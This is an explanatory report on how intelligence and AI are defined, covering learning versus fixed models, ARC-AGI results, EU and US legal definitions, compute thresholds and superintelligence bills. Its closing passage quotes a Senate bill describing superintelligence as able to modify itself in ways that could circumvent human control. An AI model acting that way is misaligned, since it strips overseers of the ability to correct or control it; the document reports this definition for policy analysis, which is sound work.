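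| Language model with fixed weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, until the session ends |
| Brain emulation | No | Yes, if it copies how connections change | Yes | Yes |

A brain emulation would be a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce the workings of a particular person's brain. Nobody has emulated a human brain. The makers would scan the brain and copy its structure without training the system, although the person would have spent a lifetime learning. If the emulation worked, it would presumably be about as intelligent as the person. So a system can be intelligent even if its makers did not train it.

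A program that people wrote by hand can also learn a good deal, as Samuel's checkers player did. Case and Danger present a recent example, AlexNot, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that each show a few coloured grids before and after an unstated change, which the solver must work out and apply to a new grid. AlexNot searches for short programs that fit the examples, repeatedly altering candidates and keeping the better ones. It has no neural network. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. That score is low, but for each puzzle it solved, AlexNot found a rule that nobody had given it. Conversely, a spam filter that a company trains once and never updates is a product of machine learning but no longer learns.

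It is harder to say whether language models learn while people use them. Their *weights*, the numbers adjusted in training, stay fixed during use. But a model computes each new word from its *context*, which is all the text of the session so far, so an explanation or a few worked examples early on can affect everything it writes afterwards.

### Turing's child machine

In the last part of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how to produce a machine that could play his imitation game. He thought it would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might just complete the program if none of their work was discarded, so he wanted a quicker method.

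Turing proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. This would resemble evolution but go faster, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could choose a suitable fix instead of waiting for a lucky one.

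Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. The machine would become less likely to repeat whatever it had done just before a punishment, and more likely to repeat whatever it had done just before a reward. Turing taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also recognized that these signals carry little information. A child who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. So the teacher would also need to give instructions in some language.

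All of this suggests that training is the quickest way to build an intelligent machine, but not that the machine must keep learning once it exists. An adult mind that sixty people had programmed by hand could pass Turing's test just as well.

Turing also explained how a machine's rules can change even though they determine how it will react to whatever happens to it, a puzzle that still confuses discussions of language models. He replied that the rules that change in learning are lesser ones, valid only for a time, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Congress passes and repeals laws under a constitution that stays the same. In a language model, the weights are like the constitution and the contents of the context are like the ordinary laws, so the fact that the weights are fixed doesn't mean the model can't learn.

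### Unforeseen situations and scarce resources

Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, argue that a useful machine must be able to learn after its release. They want it to help people in many situations, including ones its developers never foresaw. A machine that cannot learn will always react to a given situation in the same way, so its users cannot correct its mistakes. Mikolov and his colleagues regard the need for learning as uncontroversial, and think the main flaw of early symbolic AI was the assumption that people could program an intelligent machine largely by hand.

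"A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence" (2015) proposed a kindergarten for machines, in a world made entirely of text. A scripted teacher sets tasks and gives rewards of 1 or −1, and the learner has to pick up the teacher's language and then build new skills on old ones. The aim was that a machine that had learned addition would then learn subtraction easily, as a person would. According to the paper, machine learning systems at the time could not do this because they had no way to store skills in long-term memory and combine them.

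Their argument has merit, but it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of unforeseen situation. Deep Blue met thousands of chess positions that nobody had seen before and played them well without learning anything, because its existing methods covered them. The program would need to learn only in a situation that those methods did not cover, such as a change in the rules of chess. Developers can also correct a program's mistakes by releasing a new version. This is slow, and users may reasonably want something better, but it shows that the argument is about what makes a machine useful. Mikolov and his co-authors acknowledge this by offering a list of desirable properties instead of a definition of intelligence.

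Wang defines a system as intelligent if it can "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". He breaks the second half of this definition into three conditions. The system is finite, so it has to manage its memory and processing power. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a correct answer may come too late to be useful. And it is open, so nobody restricts what people may tell it or ask of it.

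Adaptation means using past experience to deal with the future. It must happen within the lifetime of a single system, which excludes the evolution of a species. It refers to the attempt, not the result, so a system that sensibly adjusts to its past has adapted even if the future turns out to be completely different and the adjustment makes matters worse.

For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", which we call instinct in animals and computation in computers. He does not consider instinct inferior, since it is usually simpler and more efficient in a stable environment. Intelligence is useful when things change, but not too fast, and neither instinct nor intelligence helps when everything is unpredictable. A program that solves a problem by trying every possibility is not intelligent by this definition, however good its answers, which matches most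 people's intuition.

Wang's definition gives a clear reason why learning should matter: a system with limited knowledge in an open world has no alternative. The definition judges a system by what it does when its preparation is not enough, rather than by what it can do. The drawback is that it excludes a system that performs superbly because its preparation is always enough.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

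François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, proposed in 2019 to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Skill itself is only the output. Anyone can buy as much of it as they like, for a given task, by writing in the solution or by supplying enough training data. His definition therefore compares the skill with what it cost, using these terms:

- **Scope** is the range of tasks on which to judge the system.
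- **Priors** are what the system already has that bears on a task before it starts, including anything its developers built in.
- **Experience** is the information about the task that it gets from practice or data.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the situations in the test differ from those the system has prepared for.

Leaving out some weights and averages, a system that reaches a given level of skill at a task scores

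generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new game with a difficulty of 0.5. Both start with 1 unit of priors, but the first needs 1 unit of experience and scores 0.25, while the second needs 9 units and scores 0.05. The first is five times as intelligent on this game, even though they play equally well. Deep Blue would score badly on this measure because IBM's engineers supplied most of what it knew about chess.

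The ARC tests try to measure this efficiency with puzzles that nobody can prepare for in detail. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the current version, a set of small games without instructions. The games avoid language and outside knowledge and rely only on basic notions that people acquire very early, such as objects. When the test came out in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100 per cent for humans and 0.26 per cent for the best AI systems.

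That gap closed within months. By December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a perfect score for GPT-6.2 Astra, but only when it used the provider adapter, which preserves a model's reasoning between moves. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes.

| Score on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
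| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | Not given |

Much of the difference comes from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved once it could keep its reasoning and condense long sessions. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, Sol then solved all six levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows the same pattern. Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and at least 96.7 per cent with the adapter at every setting. People keep their train of thought from one move to the next, so the adapter seems the fairer basis for comparing a model with a person.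 ARC Prize nevertheless thinks that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness.

Completing a game shows skill, but under Chollet's definition, intelligence depends on how much experience it took to acquire that skill. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could solve the games.

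Measured by number of actions, Astra learns a new game more efficiently than a typical person, but it looks less efficient when measured by cost. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, enough to pay for more than a thousand human attempts at the testers' rates, and the whole benchmark has only hundreds of environments. Chollet also divides by both experience and priors, and the number of actions measures only experience. A language model has had an enormous amount of training before its first move, possibly including a great many puzzle games. People have a lifetime of experience too, and nobody has a good way to compare the two.

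Progress on the older puzzles was almost as quick. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24 per cent in 2025. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen's winning system reached 91.25 per cent. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. Training on vast amounts of text therefore helps a great deal on these puzzles, but a system can solve some of them without it.

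ARC Prize acknowledges that the tests have limits. The games are short, and the same action always has the same effect, which is seldom true outside a game. The next version, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. Still, anyone who believes that intelligence is efficient learning and that current systems lack it now has to explain these results.

### Experts who rarely need to learn

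In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) accept that coping with scarce knowledge and resources is a key mark of intelligence, but think that his definition leaves out two sorts of intelligent system. A *resilient expert* has such rich knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely faces such scarcity. Their example is the bee, which navigates by landmarks, the sun, the polarisation of light on overcast days, and tracking its own speed and direction. A *fragile genius* does one impressive thing and copes badly with everything else, like a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed or dress himself. Crosby and Shevlin say that most of us are fragile geniuses, since few people could find food or build a shelter without the society around them. They would give success at complex tasks more weight in the definition.

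These examples count more against requiring scarcity than against requiring learning. A bee inherits its navigational equipment but has to learn where its hive is and what the landmarks look like, and the composer presumably learned to compose. Crosby and Shevlin go further, though, and ask us to imagine an expert with ample knowledge and resources in every domain. Such a system might never have to learn anything, and it seems wrong to call it unintelligent merely because it was well prepared.

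A more realistic case supports the same conclusion. Suppose someone could copy everything an experienced doctor knows into a program that cannot learn. On its first day it would diagnose patients as well as the doctor. Ten years later it would miss new diseases and recommend outdated drugs, but we would probably say its knowledge was out of date, not that it had become stupid.

A person can lose most of the capacity for lasting learning and keep a good deal of intelligence, as the case of Henry Molaison shows. In 1953 a surgeon trying to cure his epilepsy removed parts of his brain, including much of the hippocampus, and for the rest of his life Molaison could hardly form new lasting memories of facts or events. He still held conversations, did crosswords and scored above average on intelligence tests. He could also still learn some skills. Over several days he got better at tracing shapes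 in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised.

He could, however, follow what someone had just told him, and this ability seems much harder to do without. A frozen doctor that could not use a patient's first answer to interpret the second would be useless, and a general assistant that could not pick up an unfamiliar task from an explanation would hardly be general. How much learning intelligence requires therefore depends on how broad an ability one has in mind. A chess program needs none, but a system that has to deal with whatever people bring to it needs to improve within a session, even if it forgets the session afterwards.

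Definitions like McCarthy's, which count only success at achieving goals, have much the same result without mentioning learning. An agent does well on Legg and Hutter's measure only if it can find out which of many environments it is in, so learning raises its score. But an agent that could get the same rewards without learning would score the same.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block described an agent of this kind in 1981, and Maudlin's enormous look-up table is a version of it. Programmers list every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that remark, picks one and types the next line. After the judge answers, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up. Block thought the machine was no more intelligent than a toaster,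 and that any intelligence it displayed belonged to its programmers.

Definitions that count only success have a serious problem, because they make the table intelligent, at least for an hour. Simply adding a requirement to learn does not solve it, because the table appears to learn. If you tell it at the start that your name is Anna and ask for your name forty minutes later, it will answer correctly, because the sensible conversations that begin that way contain the right name. If you teach it a card game you have just invented, it will play better after a few corrections. Judged by behaviour alone, it improves within a session and acquires new skills.

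Wang's and Chollet's definitions can exclude the table because they take account of what a system starts with. The table never lacks knowledge during the hour, so it has nothing to adapt to. Its priors include every reply it will ever give, so its efficiency at acquiring skills is close to zero. The problem with the table seems to be that it stores its answers and never works anything out. This objection does not depend on learning, because it would not apply to a fixed program that worked out each reply from a modest set of rules.

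Small tables of this sort exist. Chess programs use endgame tables that give a perfect move in each of more than 400 trillion positions, all with seven pieces or fewer. The tables outperform any grandmaster in those positions, yet people who use them say they are looking up the answer, not consulting a stronger player.

Block's own table could never exist. A hundred words take less than a minute to say, but if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of that length, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

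Even though a machine that answers from a complete list of replies could never be built, it can still refute the claim that intelligence simply is good performance, because that claim is about what the word means and an imaginary case only has to make sense. The impossibility matters a great deal when judging real machines. A machine that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge chooses can't be reading from a complete list, so it must be producing its replies from something far smaller. Success across a wide and unpredictable range of tasks is therefore strong evidence that a system does more than store answers. The evidence is weak when the range is narrow, as in chess endgames, or when the system may have seen the questions before, which is why ARC Prize keeps some of its puzzles secret. Even the strongest performance would not show that the system learns in use, since a fixed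 program could also work out its answers.

### Is machine learning really learning?

The logician Selmer Bringsjord and three co-authors have argued that machine-learning systems do not learn. They base this on what they call real learning in the formal sciences, the kind that has gone on in schools since Euclid. To have really learned a mathematical function, a student must be able to answer questions about its definition, work out its values, and prove that those values are right. A neural network trained on examples of the function can at best produce the values, usually as approximations, and has no proof that they are right. Bringsjord and his co-authors asked which machine that had learned the function 4x − 5 could prove that its value approaches 7 as x approaches 3, an exercise for beginners in calculus textbooks.

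They were right about the typical neural network of 2018, which only turned inputs into outputs. But their standard excludes far too much to be an account of learning in general. A toddler learning to talk would fail it, and so would a dog learning its name. They concede that hardly any conception of learning in psychology matches theirs, except Piaget's account of how children come to reason logically. This suggests that they have described one valuable kind of learning, the mastery of a subject with proofs, and reserved the word "learning" for it.

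Their question about the textbook exercise can now be answered too. The difference between 4x − 5 and 7 is four times the difference between x and 3, so the first stays below any chosen amount when the second stays below a quarter of that amount. Current language models write such proofs easily, and much harder ones too. Faisal mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge produced working with Claude. Bringsjord and his co-authors chose to test understanding by asking questions so that they could avoid arguing about what understanding is. By that test, a model that can state the definition, compute the values and prove them right has learned the function. Bringsjord could object that these models have absorbed a great many proofs from text without understanding any, but that would reopen the argument the test was chosen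 to avoid.

### What current models keep after a session

The leading language models now learn well within a session and can acquire skills they weren't trained in. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra invented its own shorthand for recording positions and plans. In a separate trial that let it run code, it wrote a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no such tools, so this trial measures the model and its tools together.

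Learning from repeated practice came later. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models play the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially from one playthrough to the next, and they gain almost as much as people do. Earlier models could follow a game's rules but didn't get much better at playing it. This improvement is stronger evidence of learning than a high score on any single playthrough, because a model that already played well from its training would not be expected to improve so much.

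None of this requires changing the weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that uses this method explicitly. It tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules of a game. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files, and rereads them once the session has grown too long for the model to hold. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using a single graphics card, and Frieder did not train any weights on the test games.

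Files like these make it harder to separate learning within a session from lasting change. If a system keeps its notes and consults them next month, the whole system has learned from experience even though the model inside it hasn't changed. People rely on notebooks too. But notes are a poor substitute for some kinds of learning. A diary would have helped Molaison, but it would not have cured his amnesia. Someone who reads detailed notes on playing the violin still can't play, and a model has to find the right entry, and have room for it, every time it needs one.

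*Continual learning*, in which a system keeps adjusting its weights after release, would come closer to how people learn. The main obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*. A neural network stores many skills in the same weights, so training it on a new task can overwrite what it learned from old ones. Researchers have tried to prevent this by mixing old examples in with the new, or by protecting the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. Crosby and Shevlin wrote in 2020 that lifelong, cumulative and open-ended learning was the goal of some reinforcement learning research, but "a long way away". Companies still normally keep the weights of their main chatbots fixed between releases. Another reason to keep them fixed is that a model that kept changing would no longer be the one its developers had tested.

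By Wang's definition, current models are intelligent to a degree. They accept almost any task that can be put into words and adapt to it with limited knowledge and time. But most of what they know comes from training that ended before anyone used them, and when a session ends, they lose whatever they worked out in it unless it was saved in outside notes. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing long-term memories. This is a weakness in a colleague or an assistant, and it is a good reason to deny that a system matches people in every respect, but a poor one to deny that it is intelligent, unless one would also deny that Henry Molaison was intelligent after he lost most of his ability to form new long-term memories.

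## Do legal definitions of AI require machine learning?

A company that sells a program for diagnosing infections needs to know whether the law treats the program as AI. The broad definitions in the European Union's AI Act and in American federal statutes do not clearly require machine learning. Laws about the most powerful models do, because they apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation.

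### Researchers and policymakers

In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, P. M. Krafft and colleagues compared how researchers and policymakers define AI. They surveyed researchers through mailing lists in 2019 and collected 40 policy documents from the previous two years or so. They sorted the definitions with a scheme from Russell and Norvig's textbook, which separates those that compare AI with people from those that compare it with an ideal, such as achieving specified goals or reasoning correctly.

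Of the 18 researchers who wrote their own definition, 72 per cent described AI in terms of an ideal. In a second survey, 65 per cent of 86 researchers preferred an example definition of this kind to one that mentioned human intelligence. By contrast, 57 per cent of the definitions in the policy documents compared machines with people. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

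Krafft and colleagues worry that policymakers who think of AI as humanlike will concentrate on future machines and overlook present ones. In their first survey, 80 per cent of 98 researchers agreed that automated licence-plate readers are AI, but an earlier study had found that city employees did not think of them that way. The researchers also agreed about most of the other products. For example, 93 per cent said Siri was AI, and none said binoculars were. The only product that divided them much was the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60 per cent considered AI.

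However, the study provides little evidence about machine learning. One example of an "ideal" definition was Google's "computer programming that learns and adapts", and a researcher may have picked it because it mentions learning, not because it describes an ideal. Most of the documents were also guidance rather than statutes.

Paul Weitzel (2025), in the law review article *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 100 official definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would cover a sundial, and another third had no definition. A sundial turns an input, the position of the sun, into useful information without anyone's help, so a definition that mentions only inputs and useful outputs can't exclude it.

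### How the EU arrived at "infers"

Krafft and colleagues recommended a definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in May 2019. The definition covers machine-based systems that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. It mentions neither human intelligence nor machine learning. It covers licence-plate readers, as Krafft and colleagues wanted, but also seems to cover thermostats, which decide when to turn on the heating.

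When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it combined similar wording with a list of techniques. Software had to use at least one of them to count as AI:

- machine learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

Under this proposal, a chess program that relied only on search would have counted as AI, and so would a spreadsheet that fitted a line to sales figures, provided it produced a prediction or something similar. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, thought this too broad. In December 2022 it agreed on a text that dropped the separate list, including the item on statistics and search. A system now had to infer how to achieve its objectives using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

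The final Act, which became law in 2024, lists no techniques in its definition of AI. The definition follows the OECD's November 2023 revision almost word for word. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is machine-based and works with "varying levels of autonomy". It has explicit or implicit objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs can be decisions, recommendations, predictions or content, and must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The OECD added the word "content" in its revision, which makes clear that the definition covers chatbots and image generators.

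Most of these conditions exclude very little, so the definition's scope depends almost entirely on the word "infers". The techniques still appear in recital 12, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, which names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as ways to enable inference. The recital also says that the definition should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Expert systems are knowledge-based, but people write their rules, so the recital seems to both include and exclude them.

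### The Commission's examples

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) were meant to clarify the EU's legal definition. The Commission published a first version in February 2025 and formally adopted the guidelines that July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but they show which actual programs the Commission would classify as AI systems.

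| Program | AI system? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled messages | Yes | It learns patterns from data |
| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | Yes | It draws conclusions from knowledge that experts encoded |
| Database search for last month's customers | No | It follows fixed instructions, without learning, reasoning or modelling |
| Learned model that speeds up part of a weather simulation | No | It only makes an established physical model faster to compute |
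| Forecast that always predicts the historical average price | No | A basic statistical rule can achieve its performance |
| Chess program that searches with minimax and a heuristic evaluation | No | It applies predefined rules and needs no prior learning from data |

On this reading, machine learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be AI. The medical expert system qualifies without it, and the weather model uses it but does not qualify. The Commission concedes that some simple prediction systems might also technically count as machine learning.

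A system does not have to learn during use either. Article 3(1) says that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the Commission takes "may" to mean that this is optional. A chatbot with fixed weights is therefore an AI system even if it retains nothing from its conversations.

The Commission aims to separate AI from simpler, traditional software while leaving room for new technology. It warns against applying the definition mechanically and declines to give a complete list of systems that qualify. It can leave the definition somewhat vague because calling a program AI usually has no legal consequences. The Act prohibits certain practices and regulates high-risk uses, such as some in employment and law enforcement, but the Commission says the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements.

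### Where the classification breaks down

The chess program is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Commission's guidelines. Paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that enable a system to infer, but paragraph 48 excludes a chess program that works by searching. The Commission explains that classical heuristic programs apply predefined rules instead of learning from data, and may adapt and generalise less well than systems that learn. All of this is also true of MYCIN, which applied rules and strengths of evidence that it got from doctors and never revised.

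A chess program's minimax search reaches conclusions that nobody wrote down, just as MYCIN did when it chained its rules together, so it is wrong to say that expert systems reason while chess programs only calculate. The Logic Theorist is even harder to classify, because it deduced theorems from axioms, which paragraph 39 includes, but used rules of thumb to shorten the search, which paragraph 48 seems to exclude. Deep Blue assessed king safety using a few weights that a program had fitted to grandmasters' games, so its status in EU law might depend on those weights.

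The Commission introduces its exclusions by saying that such systems "may" fall outside the definition, so a particular chess program could still count as AI. This avoids a flat contradiction but makes the example much less useful to developers. Elsewhere the Commission contrasts self-driving cars with "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", without explaining how these differ from the medical expert systems it counts as AI.

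Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, traces the confusion to recital 12 and says the guidelines have made it worse. Its best guess is that complex rules count as AI and basic ones do not, whether or not people wrote them. *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, describes inference as producing output without being bound solely by human-defined rules. That is a natural reading of the recital, but it would probably exclude MYCIN.

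The disagreement over regression matters more in practice. Logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, fits a weight to each fact about a borrower, such as income or missed payments, then converts the weighted sum into a probability of default. This is machine learning in the ordinary sense, though a very simple kind. The Commission excludes systems that improve or approximate well-established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods".

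Data Protection Report took this to mean that regression itself could be outside the Act, which would free many lenders and insurers from the duties on high-risk systems. Breaking those duties can cost a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues instead that the exclusion applies only when regression is used to optimise how a system runs, so an authority that used logistic regression to decide who gets public benefits would still be using AI.

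ICCL's reading better fits the Commission's examples, which concern weather simulation and satellite bandwidth rather than decisions about people. But it may not be enough to keep regression within the Act, because the Commission separately excludes any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", and nobody has said whether logistic regression counts as basic.

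ICCL also objects to the Commission's suggestion that long and established use could indicate that a system does only basic data processing. ICCL calls this bizarre and says that the age of a method should be irrelevant. The Commission's suggestion resembles the AI effect, and it would count against the early expert systems that the Commission includes in its definition.

The other reason is performance. The Commission excludes systems that do no better than a basic statistical rule, which brings back a definition based on level of performance, but compares systems with a simple average instead of a person. Taken literally, this would exclude an elaborate neural network that forecast tomorrow's temperature no better than last week's average did, so a developer could escape the Act by making a product worse. No regulator is likely to accept that argument.

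The Commission kept all these passages in the July version. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses in areas such as employment, essential services and law enforcement. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, reports that these duties will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The Act's prohibitions already apply, and they depend on the same definition.

### Two American definitions

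Congress first defined AI in law in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, according to *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for people who draft laws. The act gives five descriptions, and a system needs to fit only one. The illustrative examples in this table do not come from the act.

| Description, shortened | Example that seems to fit |
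|---|---|
| Works in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or learns from experience and improves with data | A spam filter that learns from its users |
| Solves tasks that require human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action | Deep Blue |
| Is designed to think or act like a human, including cognitive architectures and neural networks | ELIZA |
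| Is a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task | A program that learns to recognise faces |
| Is designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals | A robot that plans its own route |

American defence law does not require machine learning, since Deep Blue and ELIZA can qualify as AI without it. But machine learning is almost sufficient, because the act includes any artificial system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. A simple forecasting program that the Commission would exclude might therefore count as AI under the act.

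In his chapter of the handbook, Mark Dalton warns that the definition could cover conventional automation and basic statistical models. This breadth encourages "AI washing", in which people call ordinary software AI to attract money or prestige. Sloman's objection about pocket calculators also applies, since arithmetic arguably requires human-like cognition. The breadth has advantages for the act's own purposes. The Defense Department wanted one official to oversee many kinds of project and track spending on them, and there is no fine for including a borderline program in the budget. Dalton thinks problems arise when people reuse the definition for regulation, which requires more precision.

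The other definition is in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Presidents Biden and Trump have both used it in executive orders. It repeats most of the OECD's 2019 text and adds that AI systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options for information or action.

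In the handbook's chapter on this act, Nathan Walker praises it for not specifying any technique. The act's wording names none, but its requirement to form models is ambiguous. MYCIN meets the requirement if a model is a description of the current situation, because it recorded a patient's symptoms and test results, but not if a model is a general pattern that the system has extracted from data, because its general knowledge came from doctors. The second reading would require something very like machine learning.

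Some drafters avoid the problem by regulating decisions instead of AI. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill in Congress, concerns "automated decision systems", whatever technology they use. A similar Canadian government directive covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision makers, explicitly including rules-based systems and regression. A Canadian federal office that used logistic regression to decide who gets benefits would not have to argue about whether this was AI. Cavello and colleagues point out that when ChatGPT prompted the OECD and others to revise their definitions, technology-neutral definitions needed no update.

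### Counting the operations used in training

Laws aimed at the most powerful models apply only to systems that use machine learning. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It starts with a broad definition of an AI model, much like the OECD's, and narrows it. A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on a broad set of data and adaptable to many different tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

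A hand-written program has no training run, so it could never be a frontier model, even if it could do everything GPT-6.2 Astra does. This gap is harmless for now because nobody knows how to write such a program. Machine learning is not enough to make a program a frontier model, however, since hardly any trained models come near the threshold.

Engineers estimate the operations in a language model's main training run by multiplying the number of weights the model uses by the number of text fragments in its training, and then by six. They multiply by six because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a fragment and about four more when the training procedure calculates how to adjust the weight. A model that used 300 billion weights and trained on 20 trillion fragments would need about 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about a third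 of California's threshold but well above 10²⁵, the point at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose systemic risk.

These thresholds use the amount of computation in training as a proxy for a model's capability. In December 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, provided evidence that this works badly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026), in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic as saying that many of them used "considerably less", and adds that the figure includes the later stages of training, which California also counts. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models could still be above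 the threshold, since the claim covers only "most" models.

If Anthropic's figures are right, California's reporting duty for new frontier models does not apply to most of its 2026 Claude models, however capable they are. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

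A lower threshold would cover more models, but it would go out of date in the same way. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds, a model that used to take 2 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 × 10²⁴ and fall below the lower threshold despite being equally capable. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

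Training compute is also hard for outsiders to check. They can easily find out that a company used machine learning, but laboratories usually keep the amount of computation secret, and McCandlish says that people had generally overestimated Anthropic's. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run. Rules based on all three would fit the danger better, but regulators would again have to measure ability, which they can avoid by counting operations.

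## How do proposals to ban or limit superintelligence define it?

Nobody knows how much computation would produce superintelligence, so a training compute threshold is of little use for banning it. Campaigners and legislators have therefore defined superintelligence by what it could do, but their definitions differ widely. One covers only systems that are far better than everyone at nearly everything. Another covers systems that merely match people at many things, so it may include products already on sale.

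### From "significantly outperform" to "match or exceed"

The most demanding definition is in the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. "All humans" could mean each person individually or people working together, and a program that outperformed the best chemist might still do worse than a chemistry department. A criminal court would have to decide which meaning applies, although a petition can leave it open.

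Three weeks earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), also called S.2938. Under this bill, an artificial superintelligence must exhibit, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of these characteristics:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
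- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including those related to decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
- It can potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

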